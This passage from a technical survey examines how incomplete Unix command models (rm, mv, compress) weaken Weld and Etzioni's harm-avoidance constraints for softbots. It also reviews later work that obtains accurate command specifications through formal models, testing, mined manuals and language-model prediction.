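In the next case, the `rm` operator correctly predicts that the command will delete the file. The softbot needs disk space, plans to delete `paper.tex`, and evades the conflict by first archiving the file. Ann's colleague Bob can also edit it.

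| Time | Event | `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` in the model | Is the latest version on tape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | softbot plans to archive and then delete the file | false | no |
| 9:05 | softbot archives the file | true | yes |
| 9:10 | Bob adds a section | true | **no** |
| 9:15 | softbot runs `rm paper.tex` | true | no |

According to the model, the constraint holds at every step, but Bob's new section is gone.

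Whether the softbot broke the constraint depends on the meaning of `written.to.tape`. If it means that some version of the file is on tape, the constraint also held on the real machine but was too weak to protect Bob's work. If it means that the current version is on tape, Bob's edit made `written.to.tape` false without the softbot's knowledge, and the `rm` then broke the constraint.

The second meaning offers better protection, but whoever writes the operators must list the effect `¬written.to.tape(?f)` in every operator for a command that changes a file's contents. If the softbot itself edits the file between the backup and the deletion, the planner can then detect the conflict and archive the file again. If one editing operator omits the effect, the softbot can lose its own changes even on a machine that nobody else uses.

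No improvement to the operators would reveal Bob's edit, because the edit is not a step in the plan. Just before running `rm`, the softbot could compare the file's modification time with the time of the backup. But that check could miss a replacement file that Bob had moved in from another disk, because the moved file keeps its old modification time.

`dont-disturb` has a related gap because it protects only conditions that were true at the start. Suppose the softbot starts at 9:00, Bob creates `results.tex` at 9:10, and the softbot runs `rm *` at 9:15. At 9:00 the file neither existed nor had a copy on tape, so the protected condition was false for it, and the softbot can delete it without violating the constraint. The gap does not matter if the agent is the only cause of change, as Weld and Etzioni assume, because any new file would then be the agent's own.

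### Deleting one of two names

An inaccurate operator can also cause the test to report harm that will not occur. Suppose the earlier 40 MB file, named both `run.dat` and `spare.dat`, is not on tape, and the user asks the softbot to remove `run.dat` because the second name is enough.

The simple `rm` operator has the unconditional effect that the file no longer exists, so `violation` returns `¬written.to.tape(f1)`, where `f1` is the file. The softbot must copy 40 MB to tape, or refuse if no tape drive is available. The real command would remove only one name, and the contents would remain available as `spare.dat`.

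The operator is missing a condition:

```
when ?f has no other entry:
    ¬isa(?f, file)
```

The planner can now confront the effect, because the file already has another entry. The softbot can check the link count with `ls -l` and then run `rm run.dat` without a backup. If the plan also deletes `spare.dat`, the test will flag whichever `rm` comes last.

The fuller `rm` operator given earlier destroys a file only if the file has no other directory entry and no program has it open. The second condition is right for predicting disk use, but it would let a harmful plan pass the test. The planner could confront the deletion by having a program open the file. The file would then survive the `rm`, but its contents would disappear when the program closed it, when no `rm` was running. It is safer to make the effect on the file's existence depend only on there being no other entry.

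### What the guarantee depends on

The planner computes each description Wⱼ in the definition of `dont-disturb` by applying an operator to the previous description. If the operators and the starting description are accurate, and nothing else changes the machine, a guarantee about those descriptions is also a guarantee about the files. Otherwise, the guarantee covers only the model. With the incomplete `mv` operator, for example, the plan satisfies the definition in the model, but the real command destroys a file.

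An omitted effect can hide harm, as it did with `mv`, and an omitted condition can cause a false alarm, as with `rm` on one of two names. For effects that help to satisfy a constraint, such as writing a file to tape, the results are reversed. For example, Golden's operator for creating a `tar` archive has no condition that the files be readable. If a softbot relied on a similar operator for its backups, the test would allow it to delete an unreadable file that `tar` had skipped.

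| Error in the operator | Effect that can break the constraint, such as `¬isa(?f, file)` | Effect that can satisfy it, such as `written.to.tape(?f)` |
|---|---|---|
| the author omits the effect | hidden harm | false alarm |
| the author omits a condition on the effect | false alarm | hidden harm |

An author who is unsure should therefore list possible harm, but list protection only if it is certain. But when planning to reach a goal, the planner should count only on effects that are certain. If `rm` might free 40 MB, a planner that treats the gain as certain may stop before it has freed enough space. When the outcome is uncertain, a single list of effects cannot meet both requirements. The author would need to separate effects that may occur from those that must occur, or give exact conditions and have the softbot check them.

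Each of these cases breaks an assumption that Weld and Etzioni stated, so none of them refutes their work. They required every operator to list its changes to every predicate it affects, which `mv-short` does not do. They assumed that the agent is the only cause of change, which Bob's edit contradicts. They also assumed that effects are completely predictable, which is not true of an `rm` operator that ignores other names. They did not claim to have found the "right" way to formalize harm, and they wrote that the most important open question was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

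Answering that question would help with Bob's edit and with finding out whether `paper.tex` exists, but it would not fix the incomplete `mv` operator. A softbot with complete information about the files on a machine that nobody else used would still overwrite `paper.tex` if its operator did not include the loss among its effects. Weld and Etzioni assumed complete operators but did not list how to obtain them as an open question. The closest question they listed was how an agent's safety relates to software safety in general.

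### Is `compress` reversible?

`restore` constraints rely on the agent being able to undo its changes. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then uses the violation test to find effects that break a `restore` constraint, and adds a cleanup goal for each condition that was true at the start. If it cannot meet a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. It also tests the cleanup steps, because they can violate constraints too. In Weld and Etzioni's example, cleaning a countertop can put crumbs on a clean floor.

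The procedure can leave a mess that another plan would have avoided. If the planner could reach the goal with either of two actions and happens to choose the one whose effects it cannot undo, it abandons the cleanup goal without going back to try the other action. Weld and Etzioni considered letting the planner go back, but that could lead to a search through every way of reaching the goal.

They report that this problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, partly because "most actions are reversible". Their software example is `compress`, which `uncompress` reverses. A softbot can uncompress old mail files, search them for a message, and then recompress them. If each change is easy to undo and the cleanup goals do not interfere with one another, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

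The claim is true of a file's contents, since `uncompress` recovers the original data exactly, but other properties may not return to their old values. The table is based on the assumption that `uncompress` handles a file's owner and timestamps the same way `compress` does.

| Property | After `compress` and then `uncompress` |
|---|---|
| contents and name | same as before |
| modification time | same as before |
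| status-change time | new |
| owner, if Ann's softbot runs the commands on Bob's file | normally Ann |
| second name for the same file | now refers to a separate file |

Some versions of `compress` do not process a file with two names, so the last row applies only to versions that do. With those versions, a 40 MB file with two names becomes two 40 MB files, and later edits to one do not appear in the other.

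A `restore` constraint on ownership would not necessarily help with Bob's file. If the operators list no effect on ownership, the test finds nothing to clean up. Even if they listed one, Ann's softbot could not normally give the file back to Bob.

Reversal can also depend on what happens between the two commands. Suppose a disk has 20 MB free, and `compress` replaces a 40 MB file with a 16 MB one. The disk now has 44 MB free, which is enough for `uncompress` to restore the 40 MB original before removing the compressed version. If Bob saves a 10 MB file in the meantime, only 34 MB remains, and `uncompress` fails.

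So if the disk has enough room, `uncompress` is a reliable inverse for a file that Ann owns and that has only one name, which probably describes most old mail files. Many other commands are also easy to undo. The softbot can usually reverse `cd`, `chmod` or a simple renaming if it remembers the earlier value. But `rm`, an `mv` that overwrites a file, and `lpr` have no inverse, and the first two can do the most damage. That so many commands are reversible is therefore good evidence that tidiness is often easy, but weak evidence about safety.

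Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that some changes cannot be undone and that some goals legitimately use up resources. For these cases, they suggested a further constraint, `min-consume`, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. They had not worked out how to enforce it, and noted that the agent might have to examine every plan to find the one that used the least.

### Luria's concerns

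A planner from the 1980s already warned users that `mv` can overwrite an existing file. Luria's *Expressing Concern* describes KIP, the planner in the Berkeley UNIX Consultant. When a user asks how to move the file `paul` to the file `mary`, the consultant recommends `mv paul mary` and adds that "if the file mary exists, it will be deleted".

KIP uses stored warnings called concerns to find such problems. A condition concern is about something a plan needs but may not have, such as paper in the printer. A goal conflict concern links an effect of a plan to something the user probably wants to protect. Luria distinguishes a user's general interests, such as keeping the contents of one's files, from specific goals, such as keeping the contents of `mary`. Users rarely state such goals, so KIP infers them from the interests that a plan threatens.

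Each concern has a degree from one to ten, which reflects how likely the problem is and how much it matters. KIP ignores low concerns. It can set a moderate concern aside while it completes the plan, then give it as a warning. For a high concern, KIP changes the plan or looks for another, but if it finds no acceptable alternative, it can still suggest the faulty plan with a warning. In one example, when a user asks how to print a file, KIP has a moderate concern that the printer may be out of paper and a low concern that it may be offline, so the answer mentions only the paper.

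The degree can also depend on the situation. KIP normally assumes that users can write to the files they want to edit, but it drops this assumption for a file that belongs to another user, Jim. Since the user probably cannot write to Jim's file, KIP suggests copying it and editing the copy. For a file that the user's group shares, KIP suggests editing the file directly and warns that the user may lack permission.

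The violation test checks every listed effect, whereas KIP checks only the problems that someone has marked as likely. Wilensky and colleagues limit KIP in this way because even a simple command has too many conditions to check, and the consultant usually lacks the information to check them. Luria adds that comparing every effect with every possible goal would be inefficient. Weld and Etzioni's test largely avoids this inefficiency for simple constraints, since each comparison takes little computation. It still requires information, as the extra `ls -a` before `mv` illustrates.

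Concerns can also cover problems that the plan's own effects do not cause. For a plan that archives a file and then deletes it, an author could add the condition concern that nobody has edited the file since the backup. KIP could then mention this risk without predicting whether anyone would edit the file. The violation test cannot cover such a risk because it considers only the effects of the agent's actions.

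But a warning requires someone to read it and decide. A softbot that runs `mv` itself would have to look for `mary` first or ask the user, and frequent questions would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Weld and Etzioni mention Luria's work on goal conflict as a forerunner of `dont-disturb`. Their contribution includes a precise definition and a way for the planner to respond to a conflict automatically.

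Both methods depend on what their designers knew and remembered to include. KIP's goal conflict concerns refer to effects in its knowledge base, so an effect that nobody has recorded cannot trigger one. Luria entered the Unix concerns by hand, based on his own experience and conversations with other Unix users in his research group. He suggested that KIP might eventually learn how often particular plans failed and store those failures as new concerns.

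## Later ways of obtaining accurate command models

Testing for harm requires operators that list every effect, and Weld and Etzioni left that task to whoever writes the operators. Later researchers have found sources for this information other than the writer's memory. Some wrote file-system models precise enough to test against real machines, some extracted descriptions from manuals and trial runs, and some trained language models to predict what a command will do. Few of them intended their work for planners, but their results indicate how complete an operator can be.

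### Specifications for proofs

The command `mv thesis thesis/old` must fail, because it would move the directory `thesis` inside itself. Gardner and colleagues use this case to show how a specification of `rename`, the system function behind `mv`, can go wrong. In the obvious version, if the directory exists and the new name is free, the directory ends up at the new location. This version omits the requirement that the new location be outside the directory.

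One extra check fixes a single `rename`. For two renames in a row, Gardner and colleagues list three checks: one for each command, and one to ensure that the second doesn't use a path that the first has moved. If every pair of commands needed such a check, a sequence of ten would need 55 checks, 10 for the individual commands and 45 for the pairs.

Their alternative is to describe only the part of the directory tree that a command changes, along with a promise about the path that leads to it. Their rule for `rmdir` is roughly:

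```
before:   path is P/A, and the entry A at the end of P
          is an empty directory
command:  r := rmdir(path)
after:    r = 0, and the entry A is gone
```

A "frame rule" treats the rest of the file tree as unchanged, much as the STRIPS assumption does for an operator. The rule is valid only if the specification mentions everything the command uses or changes, so omitting an effect can make the model wrong, as it can in STRIPS.

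Gardner and colleagues wrote rules like this for 16 file-system commands, based on the English text of POSIX. They used the rules to prove that a software installer either installs its program or leaves the file system as it was. The rules do not cover symbolic links, and their version of `stat`, the function for looking up a file's details, returns no stored detail except file type. The proof depends on the rules being accurate, which can be checked only by comparing them with real systems.

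### Testing a specification on real file systems

*SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) made that comparison with a model that can run as a checker. The checker takes a record of function calls and replies from a real system and reports any reply that the specification does not allow. The model has separate versions for POSIX, Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's OS X.

A planning operator usually predicts one result, but a file system may be allowed several. If a program renames a file to the name of a non-empty directory, any of three errors is acceptable, depending on which check the system makes first. SibylFS therefore tracks every allowed result.

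One test script creates an empty directory and a non-empty one, then tries to give the empty directory the other's name. The specification allows the errors "already exists" and "directory not empty". SSHFS, which gives access to files on another machine, returned "operation not permitted" instead. A softbot that used error messages to choose its next step might then change permissions, even though the rename failed because the other directory contained a file.

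The test suite has 21,070 scripts. To keep the number finite, Ridge and colleagues grouped paths by properties that they expected to matter, such as whether a path ends in a slash and whether it leads to a file, a directory or nothing, and tested every possible combination. There are 2,500 generated scripts for `rename` alone, while The Open Group's suite has around 50 tests for it. Listing the combinations also showed that none of their earlier tests had used a missing file in a missing directory. But the method can miss properties that nobody thought of. If a file system gave special treatment to the name `.snapshot`, tests with a file named `f1` would not reveal it.

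On the most common Linux file systems, SibylFS accepted the results of all but 9 scripts, and most of the 9 failures came from the test setup. One readable specification can therefore account for about 21,000 observed results. However, the researchers revised the model as testing uncovered new behavior, so these results are not an independent test of its predictions.

Ridge and colleagues tested more than 40 configurations. Most behaved very similarly when calls succeeded, only one process was running, paths had no symbolic links or trailing slashes, and permissions played no part. A simple operator for the ordinary case should therefore work on many machines. The differences appeared mainly in the cases that short operators leave out:

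| System | What the tests exposed | Assumption in a softbot that this breaks |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | opening a symbolic link with certain options returns an error but replaces the link with a new file | a failed step changes nothing |
| posixovl on a VFAT disk | after certain renames, the space used by deleted files is never freed | deleting a file's last name frees its space |
| HFS+ on an older Ubuntu Linux | every `chmod` call fails | a file's owner can change its permissions |
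| SSHFS with one common option | users can get around file permissions | an unreadable file stays unreadable |

The researchers had proved that, in an earlier version of the model, a call that returns an error leaves the file system unchanged. The proof covered the POSIX, Linux and OS X variants. In practice, a failed call on FreeBSD could change the file system, so keeping Rodney's facts after a failure could be wrong even for a single system call.

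SibylFS does not model free space, so it cannot predict whether deleting a file will bring disk use below 90 percent. It also leaves out crashes, and its tests do not cover races between calls inside the operating system. The model includes timestamps, but because they are updated periodically, it allows so many possible results that checking took too long, and timestamps remained largely untested. A later thesis by Giugliano (2018), one of the developers, discusses the difficulties of adding them to the specification.

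A specification also needs maintenance as systems change. MIT course notes on *SibylFS* describe its code as available but not significantly developed since the paper came out.

### Specifications for scripts

A model of system calls does not describe a whole shell script. Lazarek and colleagues credit the CoLiS project, which studied the installation scripts of Debian Linux, with showing that idempotence is important. A script is idempotent if running it twice has the same result as running it once.

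Suppose a script copies the directory `defaults` by running `cp -r defaults settings`. The first time, `settings` does not exist, so the command creates it as a copy of `defaults`. The second time, `settings` already exists, so the command puts another copy inside it, at `settings/defaults`. An operator that describes only the first case would not predict this nested copy. If the operator had a conditional effect for each case, a planner could find the problem by applying it twice.

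The shell language needs a separate model because the shell expands variables and wildcards before running each command. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) presents Smoosh, a formal definition of the language that can also run scripts and includes a tool for viewing the shell's behavior step by step. Given a script and the values of its variables, Smoosh can compute the arguments a command will receive.

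To test the definition, Greenberg and Blatt ran Smoosh and several established shells on the POSIX test suite and on the tests that come with Modernish, a library for shell programmers.

| Shell | Failures on 418 POSIX tests | Failures on 312 Modernish tests |
|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 1 |
| bash | 4 | 20 |
| dash | 20 | 3 |
| zsh | no result | 3 |
| mksh | 35 | 3 |
| ksh | 23 | 17 |
| yash | 22 | 1 |

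Smoosh follows the standard more closely than the shells people use, which makes it a better reference but less useful for predicting what those shells will do. A softbot that sends its commands to ksh needs a model of ksh, including its departures from the standard. The published `ls` operator requires the C shell, which isn't in the comparison and has different rules for wildcards.

Smoosh would show that an empty variable turned the Steam updater's argument into `/*`. It does not specify what `rm` does with the resulting names, so predicting what the whole line does still requires a model of `rm`.

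### Learning from experiments

A program could learn what `rm` does by running it and observing the results. In 1984, Thomas Dietterich worked on a program that inferred models of Unix commands. Etzioni and colleagues planned to have softbots learn UWL operators from experiments. The main difficulty is that a command's result can depend on hidden state, which the learner does not observe.

If a learner records only the name and length of each file, then second names (hard links) and open files are hidden state. Suppose it deletes three 40 MB files. Disk use falls immediately after the first deletion. It doesn't fall after the second, because that file has another name. It falls only an hour after the third, when a program that had the file open closes it.

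The three situations look identical to the learner but have different results. It could treat `rm` as unpredictable, or it could assume that an unrecorded fact explains the difference and look for a command that reveals it, such as `ls -l`, whose link count shows that the file has a second name. The case of the open file is harder, because the learner may attribute the freed space to whatever command it ran just before the program closed the file.

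A learner may never encounter a rare condition. If one file in 50 has a second name, a learner that deletes 20 files at random has a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of never deleting such a file, in which case it would conclude that `rm` always destroys the file. It would need 149 deletions to have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one.

A learner on a shared machine can also mistake another user's changes for effects of its own commands, and it has to risk real files to find out which commands destroy them. The experimenter can greatly reduce both problems by building a small file system for each trial and discarding it afterwards.

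### Mining manuals and testing the result

In May 2025, Lazarek and colleagues proposed combining this kind of experiment with the information in manuals. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the manual and writes down the command's options and the types of its arguments.
2. A generator produces valid command lines and prepares file systems to run them in. For `rm`, it tries each combination of `-r` and `-f` on a file, a directory and a missing path.
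3. A tracer runs each command in isolation and records its system calls and changes to files.
4. A set of rules turns these records into preconditions and postconditions.

Their example output is the specification for `rm -f -r` mentioned earlier in connection with the Steam updater. It is shown here, followed by a reconstructed softbot operator for the same command.

```
mined specification for  rm -f -r $p
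  before:  $p exists and is a path to a file or directory
  after:   $p does not exist
           exit code is 0

rm-rf(?x, ?n, ?d)
  preconditions:  name(?x, ?n)
                  in(?x, ?d)
                  current-directory(softbot, ?d)
                  writable(?d)
  effects:        for every ?y, when ?y is ?x or is inside ?x:
                      ¬exists(?y)
```

If `run.dat` and `spare.dat` are two names for one file, the mined specification correctly predicts that deleting `run.dat` removes that path, because it describes a path. The operator describes objects and wrongly predicts that the file no longer exists. However, only the operator checks permission on the parent directory, and neither checks permissions further down.

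A script analyzer can use such specifications much as a planner uses operators. In one example from Lazarek and colleagues, a script runs `rm -r "$1"` and then tries to read `$1/config`. The first command's postcondition contradicts the second's precondition, so the analyzer can warn that the second command will always fail.

The proposal did not evaluate the miner. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) published an evaluation that October in *Caruca*. They note that several existing tools, including the CoLiS platform, depend on handwritten specifications. Their system, Caruca, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o only for the first step, so the model's description of what a command does never enters the specification directly. The resulting specification for `rm` covers more than the proposal's example because it includes `rm -r -f` on a missing path, which succeeds.

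Caruca generates 8,749,056 combinations of command lines and file systems for `rm`. It limits each command line to four options by default, because only nine commands in a study of more than 49,000 GitHub scripts had more than four.

Lamprou and colleagues compared the results with hand-written specifications for 60 commands and judged Caruca correct on 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a directory with an existing project history. The comparison also revealed mistakes in the hand-written specifications. One treated `grep` as always handling each line separately, but `grep -c` counts matching lines.

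The figure of 59 out of 60 is weaker evidence about side effects than it sounds, because most of the comparisons concern whether a tool can speed up a command by splitting its input. The specifications most like planning operators are those for Shseer, a tool that looks for file-system bugs in scripts. Lamprou and colleagues give the number of Shseer specifications as 12 in one place and 18 in another. Caruca matched all of them, and Shseer found the bug in each of 12 test scripts using Caruca's specifications. But comparing Caruca's specifications with hand-written ones cannot reveal an effect that both leave out.

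The language model described the syntax of 116 of the 120 commands without error. Its mistakes included leaving out three options of `sort`, and an option missing from the syntax never gets a trial run.

Lamprou and colleagues also measured how many of 666,468 commands in real scripts Caruca had tried. The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same command:

| Differences ignored | Commands covered | Share |
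|---|---|---|
| none | 66,882 | 10% |
| order of options, particular paths and numbers | 122,816 | 18% |
| also other text, but only for commands that print or filter it | 236,048 | 35% |
| also other text, for all commands | 632,780 | 95% |
| also the number of arguments | 651,733 | 98% |

The increase from 35 to 95 percent depends on treating other text arguments as interchangeable for every command. Lamprou and colleagues concede that this is invalid for a command such as `xargs`, which runs the command given in its arguments. Ignoring particular paths is more reasonable, although it would hide the difference between `paper.tex` and a file named `-r`.

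With up to four options, Caruca finished 80 of the 120 commands within an hour and would finish 96 within a day, partly according to projections. With up to two, it would finish all of them within a day except `convert`, an image program with very many options, which would take about 99 hours.

Caruca would probably find the effect that the short `mv` operator omitted, because it tries existing files for both arguments and some of those runs should replace the target. To use the result in the violation test, someone would still have to translate "the file at this path has changed" into "the old file no longer exists".

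Caruca has other omissions. The file systems it builds contain files and directories but no symbolic links, and it doesn't vary environment variables. It sorts changes into categories such as "created", "modified" and "removed", but has no category for a new owner or timestamp. It runs each command in isolation, so its trials can't show what happens when Bob edits a file while `compress` is running.

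Caruca can also generate a specification for one particular command line. A softbot could use this ability to try `mv paper.tex old` in a temporary layer over the real files and check whether `old` had changed before running the command for real. This would catch many effects that the softbot's `mv` operator omits, as long as nobody changed the directory between the trial and the real command. It would be less suitable for `lpr` or `finger`, because a trial run might print the document or contact the other machine. The sandbox protects files and separates processes, but Lamprou and colleagues do not describe any isolation from the network.

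### Predicting effects with language models

A language model can predict a command's effects without running it. In *ShIOEnv*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) wanted such predictions for honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers do. If a model can imitate the shell, the decoy does not have to run an attacker's commands.

To produce training data, they ran generated commands on virtual machines that returned to the same starting state each time. They recorded the output, the exit code, and changes to files and settings. Many randomly generated commands contain invalid or redundant options, so they scored each command by how much its arguments mattered:

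score = total weight of the shorter versions that behave differently ÷ total weight of all shorter versions

A shorter version leaves out one or more arguments, and its weight is the number of arguments that remain. For example, `uname -a -s -r` prints information about the system. The option `-a` already includes what the other two print, so only versions without `-a` behave differently from the full command. These are `-s -r`, with weight 2, and `-s` and `-r` alone, with weight 1 each, for a total of 4. All the shorter versions, three with two arguments and three with one, have a total weight of 9, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44.

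Ragsdale and Boppana wrote grammars for 86 commands so that the generator would produce only valid arguments. This raised the share of commands scoring above 0.5 from 25 to 59 percent. They then trained CodeT5, a small language model for code, and tested it on 357 commands from honeypot logs. A model trained on 100,000 commands from the grammars did better on every measure than one trained on 500,000 random commands. Valid arguments should also help a softbot that learns from experiments, since it learns very little from trials that repeat the same usage error.

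In the table, "exact match" is the share of commands whose whole prediction was right. The other columns measure how closely the predicted output and changes matched the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Exact match | Output | Changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, a honeypot with hand-written rules | 17% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
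| CodeT5, random commands | 33% | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| CodeT5, commands from grammars | 46% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| CodeT5, grammar commands scoring 0.5 or more | 48% | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The two GPT models predicted output about equally well, but GPT-4o-mini was far worse at predicting changes. A model can therefore produce a convincing reply to a command while getting its effects wrong. A convincing reply may be enough for a honeypot, but a softbot needs correct predictions of the effects, especially for commands such as `rm` and `mv` that normally print nothing when they succeed.

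Even the best exact-match score would be too low for planning. If each step had an independent 48 percent chance of being predicted correctly, a three-step plan would have an 11 percent chance of having every step right. The scoring also replaces numbers with placeholders before comparing results, so a model that predicted 42 words for a file with 5,000 could still get an exact match. The averages also don't distinguish harmless errors from missed deletions.

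The GPT models in the test are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores do not indicate how well current models would do. The trained models are limited because each learned the behavior of one fixed starting state. Ragsdale and Boppana repeated the experiment on three systems with similar results, but they write that a model would need to receive and keep track of the current state to work across different systems. A softbot would need such a model even on a single machine, because its first `mv` or `rm` changes the state that the next prediction depends on.
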